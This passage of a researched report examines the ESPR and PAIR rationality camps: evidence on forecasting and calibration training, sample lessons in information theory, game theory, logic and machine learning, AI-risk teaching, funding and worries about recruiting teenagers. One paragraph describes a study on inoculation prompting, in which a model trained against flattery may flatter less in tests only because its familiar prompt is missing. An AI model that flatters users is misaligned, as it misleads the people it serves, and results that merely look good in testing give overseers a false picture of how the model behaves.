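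(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

If the other outcome occurs, the score is 1.125. A forecaster who says 75% and is right 75% of the time therefore averages 0.375. Overconfidently saying 100% each time would worsen the average to 0.5, the same as that of someone who knows nothing and always says 50%.

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results. Each year the team randomly assigned new volunteers to a training group or a control group. The training took less than an hour and covered base rates (how often similar events have happened before), updating on new evidence, and common biases. Both groups then spent about nine months answering forecasting questions, such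 as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The trained group's Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy, were 6 to 11% better than the control group's.

This would lower a forecaster's average score from 0.30 to between 0.27 and 0.28, a modest gain from an hour of training. The comparison is slightly weaker than random assignment would normally make it, because the researchers analysed only people who had tried more than 30 questions in a year, and training may have affected who did.

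The result is encouraging about what one ESPR class can do, since the training was about as long and included the kind of updating that the Bayes class covers. But the volunteers were mostly adults with graduate education who kept forecasting for months, and those who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate. A camp lasts ten days, and Sasi says most people leave unable to remember most of the techniques. The tournaments also measured forecasts about world events, which are very different from decisions about a career.

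Evidence about calibration practice is less favourable. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and improved after it. But on true-or-false questions, the analysts started out underconfident and became more so. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made them less confident, rather than better at judging what they knew. There was no control group, but the result is a good reason for caution about the returning student's remark, because someone who lowers every estimate becomes less overconfident without necessarily becoming better calibrated. ESPR's scoring rule does at least penalise this. In a market at 50%, a player who is rightly 95% sure but writes 70% earns about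 1.4 fewer tokens on average than by writing 95%.

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested something closer to the paper markets. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and said how confident they were. One group learned after each answer whether it was right. A second group also received a score from a modified logarithmic rule and regular summaries of whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither group's calibration improved. Students at ESPR also have instructors and other players to argue with, and Martin and Mandel note that the methods that have worked usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. Even so, the results make it doubtful that keeping score is enough by itself.

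### The technical subjects

Much less is known about the technical classes. Neither ESPR nor FABRIC describes the classes on information theory, cryptography, game theory and mathematical logic. Shen gives no details of the 2017 sessions on cryptocurrencies and warns that they may not have been representative. ESPR also gives no topics or dates for the talks by Scott Aaronson and Stephen Wolfram. The examples below therefore only illustrate the subjects.

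Information theory measures information by how much uncertainty it removes. Learning that an event of probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss provides one bit. Suppose someone is looking for a friend who is in one of four rooms. If all four are equally likely, two yes-or-no questions are always enough to find the friend. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, asking about the rooms in order from most to least likely takes 1.75 questions on average. This average is the entropy of the friend's location, and no other method of asking has a lower average. In the prediction markets, a player earns five tokens for each bit of information added.

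Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, without consulting, whether to take one token for themselves or have the organiser give three tokens to the other player. They get three tokens each if both give and one each if both take. But each player gets one more token by taking, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own tokens will both take and get one each instead of three.

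One example market in Sempere's handout was on whether two randomly selected participants would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Game theory alone isn't enough to predict the outcome, because students who have lived together for a week may care about each other's tokens or their own reputations. The handout doesn't include the result.

A student-led session on the example day covers Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let T be a formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any sentence in its language. The theorem states that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P.

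By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it also proves P, so T can't establish in general that whatever it proves is true. This is surprising because a mathematician who trusts T will accept the quoted sentence for every P, including those that nobody has managed to prove.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the harmless-looking sentence but doesn't prove P. Then adding "P is false" to T as a new axiom causes no contradiction. The enlarged system proves that P is false, and therefore that P isn't provable in T. This is equivalent to the new axiom causing no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules that out, so T must prove P.

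Gödel constructed a sentence that in effect means "this sentence is not provable in T". If T proves only true things, that sentence is undecidable, which Dedekind's Army's *Löb, Gödel and vice versa* defines as T proving neither the sentence nor its negation. Löb's theorem shows that T does prove the opposite sentence, "this sentence is provable in T". T easily proves that if this sentence is provable, then it is true, because its own provability is all the sentence states. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves the sentence itself.

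## Artificial intelligence and existential risk in the programme

ESPR has had sessions on AI since at least 2017, and guests and staff have also discussed existential risk there. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers think advanced AI could pose such a risk because it may be hard to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, a problem called AI alignment. If a system were much more capable than people and pursued something else, people might be unable to correct it. AI evaluation means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave.

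A finding from 2026 illustrates the difficulties. Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from picking up a bad habit, such as flattery, from its training data. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for flattery, hoping the model will then flatter people only when asked. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists a publication titled "Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results". Conditionalization here means that a model ties what it has learned to the particular prompts it saw in training, so it may flatter people less in a test just because the familiar prompt is missing, whatever that prompt said. A developer who doesn't check for this could overestimate how well the method works.

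### What ESPR has offered since 2017

The 2017 camp had sessions on effective altruism and on machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Shen, the counsellor who wrote the post-mortem, adds that two guest speakers talked about effective altruism and existential risk.

At the 2018 camp in Edinburgh, staff held a panel on AI risk but didn't bring a speaker from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risks and has since closed. In *On an RCT for ESPR*, Sempere planned to invite one the following year and estimated that EA and existential risk made up about 10% of conversations. Sempere doesn't explain the figure, so it is probably an impression. The returning student quoted in the same draft remembered more about existential risk and choosing between causes from the year before. The student, who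 spent 15 minutes on these comments, also thought that talking to the instructors might have made participants seriously consider new options, such as founding a startup or working on AI alignment.

By 2021 ESPR advertised "AI safety" as part of its curriculum, and its past speakers included Shahar Avin, who studies existential risk. *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*, an undated call for applicants probably from 2022, also uses "AI safety". *Apply now to rationality camps* (2023) uses only "AI". For 2026 ESPR put "AI evaluation" on its home page, but *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* again uses "AI".

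The change in advertising doesn't show that the teaching changed, because an instructor could give the same class on testing a model for dangerous behaviour under any of these names. The organisers don't say why they dropped the word "safety", but it disappeared in the year PAIR started, and the new camp may have taken over some of the material.

ESPR's example day has no AI class. Existential risk could still come up in the student-led discussion of the Fermi paradox, since one proposed answer is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before anyone can detect them.

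### PAIR's classes on AI and minds

FABRIC teaches AI in more depth at PAIR, which began in the summer of 2023 as what PAIR calls "an experimental spin on the ESPR camp". The fourth camp was planned for 2026. PAIR applicants need to be able to program simple things from scratch, such as a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. ESPR lists no such requirement.

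PAIR's *Curriculum* lists information theory, optimisation and Bayesian reasoning as the theoretical subjects. Students use these to study and compare current AI systems and human minds. Typical morning classes have included Information Theory, Loss Landscapes, Predictive Processing and "Systematically improving your world model". PAIR doesn't publish its class notes, so the examples that follow are illustrations.

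A language model such as GPT gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. In training, its penalty is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is three bits if p was 1/8 and one bit if p was 1/2. ESPR's prediction markets use the same logarithm to calculate how many tokens players win or lose.

The average penalty is the model's loss, and it depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a loss landscape, each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training moves the model downhill in small steps. Suppose there is only one weight, w, and the loss is (w − 3)². At w = 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. Moving against the slope by a tenth of its size brings w to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, where the loss is zero. A real landscape has many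 valleys, and two models with equally low loss may behave differently in situations training didn't cover.

PAIR also covers transformers, the type of network that GPT uses. A transformer interprets each word with the help of the words before it. It gives each earlier word a relevance score, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from the words in those proportions. For example, when interpreting "bank" in "the fisherman sat on the bank", a transformer might give "fisherman" a score of 2 and "sat" a score of 0. If the other words are left out, the shares are in the ratio e² to e⁰, so about 88% of the information comes from "fisherman", which helps the model represent a riverbank instead of a business.

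Predictive processing is the theory that brains work by predicting their inputs and correcting the predictions that turn out wrong. In a simple Bayesian version, the size of a correction depends on how reliable the prediction and the sensation are. Suppose someone expects a suitcase to weigh 10 kg, with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the strain on their arm suggests 6 kg, with a standard deviation of 1 kg. They should correct their estimate by 2² / (2² + 1²), or 80%, of the 4 kg difference, which gives 6.8 kg. If their arm is numb and the standard deviation of the sensation is 4 kg, they should correct by only 20% of the difference, which gives 9.2 kg.

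Active inference extends the theory to behaviour. A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can change the expectation or make it come true by putting on a jumper. Jan Kulveit, who directed the first two PAIR camps, researches active inference, which may help explain why a camp about AI covers it.

*August 2024 Travels* (Feng, 2024) describes predictive coding (a closely related account of the brain) and active inference as the most interesting topic at that year's PAIR. Feng, a Carnegie Mellon University student working on robots that use models for perception and control, had never thought of the brain as a Bayesian model of that kind. Feng called the camp "not life-changing", judged it one to three times as valuable as staying at university to do research, and considered the social side the biggest part. The account doesn't mention AI safety, but it is incomplete because Feng spent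 about half the camp in isolation with Covid.

PAIR's curriculum includes some questions of ethics and safety that arise when people and AI systems interact. These come after the technical subjects and the theories of mind, and PAIR gives no examples of them. Going by the description, PAIR mainly teaches how artificial and human minds work. Students may need that knowledge to judge arguments about AI risk, but they could also use it to build more capable AI systems.

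### The teachers, and SPARC's more explicit focus on safety

Three of the eleven people on ESPR's staff page, not counting advisers, research alignment or something close to it. Kulveit, the executive director, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University in Prague and used to be a fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher in the same group, is interested in how AI systems could learn and represent values. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour.

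Anna Gajdova, another instructor, helps run a research programme on making AI beneficial. But the staff page doesn't list who teaches which classes, and an AI specialist may well teach something else at a rationality camp. Several of the same people are on PAIR's list, including Nanda as a past guest instructor.

SPARC is more open about its focus. In its appeal for 2026, it lists "AI literacy (more safety oriented)" as one of the skills it develops, next to estimation, causal inference and agency. The teachers of its AI safety classes have worked at MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. Other staff work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Students also hear guest talks from Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

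An employee of an AI developer can explain how its systems work and what worries its researchers, but has a stake in how students see the company. SPARC doesn't report what its guests said or whether it also invited critics of the industry. It also doesn't publish the content of the safety classes, so it is unclear whether they differ much from what ESPR teaches as AI evaluation.

### What the funders hoped for

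In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,035,000 to CFAR, including $120,000 for the EuroSPARC pilot, an eight-day camp with ten instructors and roughly 20 students. Open Philanthropy didn't expect the camp to go ahead that year without this money. It supported CFAR's workshops mainly because they introduced people to the EA community or strengthened their connections with it. CFAR particularly wanted more talented people to work on risks from advanced AI.

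Open Philanthropy also had reservations about CFAR as a whole: it considered the management below its usual standard and saw some risk that CFAR would mainly attract people with no background in AI. Its follow-up questions about EuroSPARC were more modest: whether it attracted good students, whether they enjoyed it, and whether SPARC's instructors thought it had been a success. Open Philanthropy planned to count changes in career plans among CFAR's alumni, but listed no such measure for the camp alone.

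The next grant had a more explicit purpose. In 2017, Open Philanthropy expected that ESPR would "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". The grants then grew, and after the team took the name FABRIC, the grants funded its camps more generally. Open Philanthropy describes the later grants in *FABRIC Rationality Camp Programs*, *FABRIC General Support* and *FABRIC General Support 2024*.

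| Date | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $120,000 | EuroSPARC pilot, through CFAR |
| 2017 | $340,000 | ESPR for two years, through CFAR |
| 2019 | $510,000 | ESPR for two years |
| 2022 | $4,715,000 | ESPR, including a residency for alumni in London |
| No date given | $500,000 | FABRIC's free camps for two years |
| February 2024 | $1,436,000 | FABRIC for two years |
| After February 2024 | $582,000 | "Exit grant" to FABRIC, for about one year |

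These seven grants total about $8.2 million, and more than half of that came in 2022. Open Philanthropy listed the 2022 grant under its work to grow the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same grant on its website under growing the EA community. The wording is therefore not enough to date any shift in purpose from EA to catastrophic risk, but both descriptions show that the funder wanted more than good mathematics teaching.

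ESPR now has a different main funder. Its 2026 FAQ credits a grant from Carina Initiatives with keeping the camps free. Carina Initiatives describes its mission as building a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, and doesn't mention AI risk. FABRIC has still received some money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of work on AI risk. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to FABRIC* records $85,000 from him in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including a matching pledge.

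A funder's aims are weak evidence about what happens in class. For 2026, for example, SPARC had $120,000 from "quant sponsors", apparently quantitative trading firms, and still advertised its AI teaching as safety-oriented. It was looking for other donors to avoid depending on these firms alone.

### Should a camp steer its students?

Open Philanthropy hoped for much the same from ESPR as Shen, who had wanted the 2017 students to become more involved in EA and rationality. The camp had only limited success by that standard. About six students (17%) got a lot out of it in this respect, but most of them already knew the ideas, so at most two were newcomers. Shen's estimate is rough, but it suggests that the two-week camp seldom made students who were new to these ideas enthusiastic about them.

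The camp might still have mattered to students who already knew about EA. Shen thought most of them would not otherwise have become more involved, because they lived in places without strong communities. In the comments, one participant said that they would have given EA significant time and money anyway, though ESPR might lead to more contact with other people in the movement. They also suggested that Shen survey everyone.

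The reader who accused Shen of planning to recruit students under false pretences had once helped run holidays for a Christian organisation. Children learned things like computer programming there, but many of the team mainly wanted to convert them. This had made the reader uncomfortable, and ESPR now did too. The reader was first alarmed by Shen's new aim for ESPR, which was to get more people thinking altruistically, with effectiveness and rationality as a bonus. The reader also objected to the post's reasoning that the future would go better if the smartest people had "a good set of ethics". Shen had written that this reasoning was present "in some form" in the decision to look for such gifted students, but no longer endorsed it when replying to the reader.

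This reader liked EA and wanted more people to think in its terms, but would have objected equally to Catholic staff using a rationality camp to win converts. The reader also predicted that recruitment would fail in the long run, because staff who disliked it would leave, students would notice, and eventually only people who already agreed would apply. Shen accepted these worries as valid. Yet the post-mortem recommends giving more weight in admissions to applicants who already know about EA and rationality, even if that means accepting somewhat less technical ability, which would deliberately bring about part of what the reader feared.

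In the camp's defence, Shen said that people had been careful not to push agendas, and that the result was "pretty good and neutral". Colleagues' objections had also kept Shen from trying very hard to sell students anything. Shen mentioned one exception unprompted, the two talks on EA and existential risk. The reader was only partly reassured, because this safeguard depended on who worked at the camp, and the objections might stop if half of the staff were enthusiastic about EA a few years later. This concern seems right, and a written rule would be a better safeguard. In its FAQ, ESPR tells parents about staff training in first aid and crisis intervention, but not about how instructors should present contested causes.

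In 2018, Sempere wrote in *On an RCT for ESPR* that the staff were still "grappling with the boundaries" between presenting an important problem and indoctrinating impressionable young people. The same note mentions a plan to invite a speaker from the Future of Humanity Institute. The plan is compatible with this concern, since a speaker can give the best arguments against a view as well as for it, and students can ask questions. A panel whose members disagree makes this easier. Sempere doesn't say who sat on the 2018 panel or what they argued, so it is impossible to tell whether it amounted to indoctrination.

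Leaving AI risk out would also have a drawback. Mathematically talented students may well go on to work in AI, and they have reason to want to hear about its dangers before they choose a career. ESPR's class on manipulative rhetoric could help them judge arguments about AI risk, if they also apply it to what their instructors say.

Established newspapers seem to have paid little attention to how ESPR handles this, and much of the later criticism of such outreach comes from within EA. In *Joey's Quick takes*, Joey objects to outreach aimed at anyone under 20, because it feels like targeting the naive and because people that young may lose interest in the years before they can achieve much. However, Joey found EA in the early twenties and admits wishing it had been sooner. *The road you might want to take* raises the concern that a community with a purpose is very hard to resist for someone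 about to leave school with no clear plans, as its author was on finding EA. The post is about Leaf and Non-Trivial, two other organisations for teenagers, but a residential camp could have an even stronger pull, because students live with the community for ten days.

34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, described a growing group of students who went to EA-adjacent summer camps in high school, joined EA clubs at university and now focus on AI risk. The camps may have led some of them to this focus, but teenagers who already worry about AI may also be more likely to apply.
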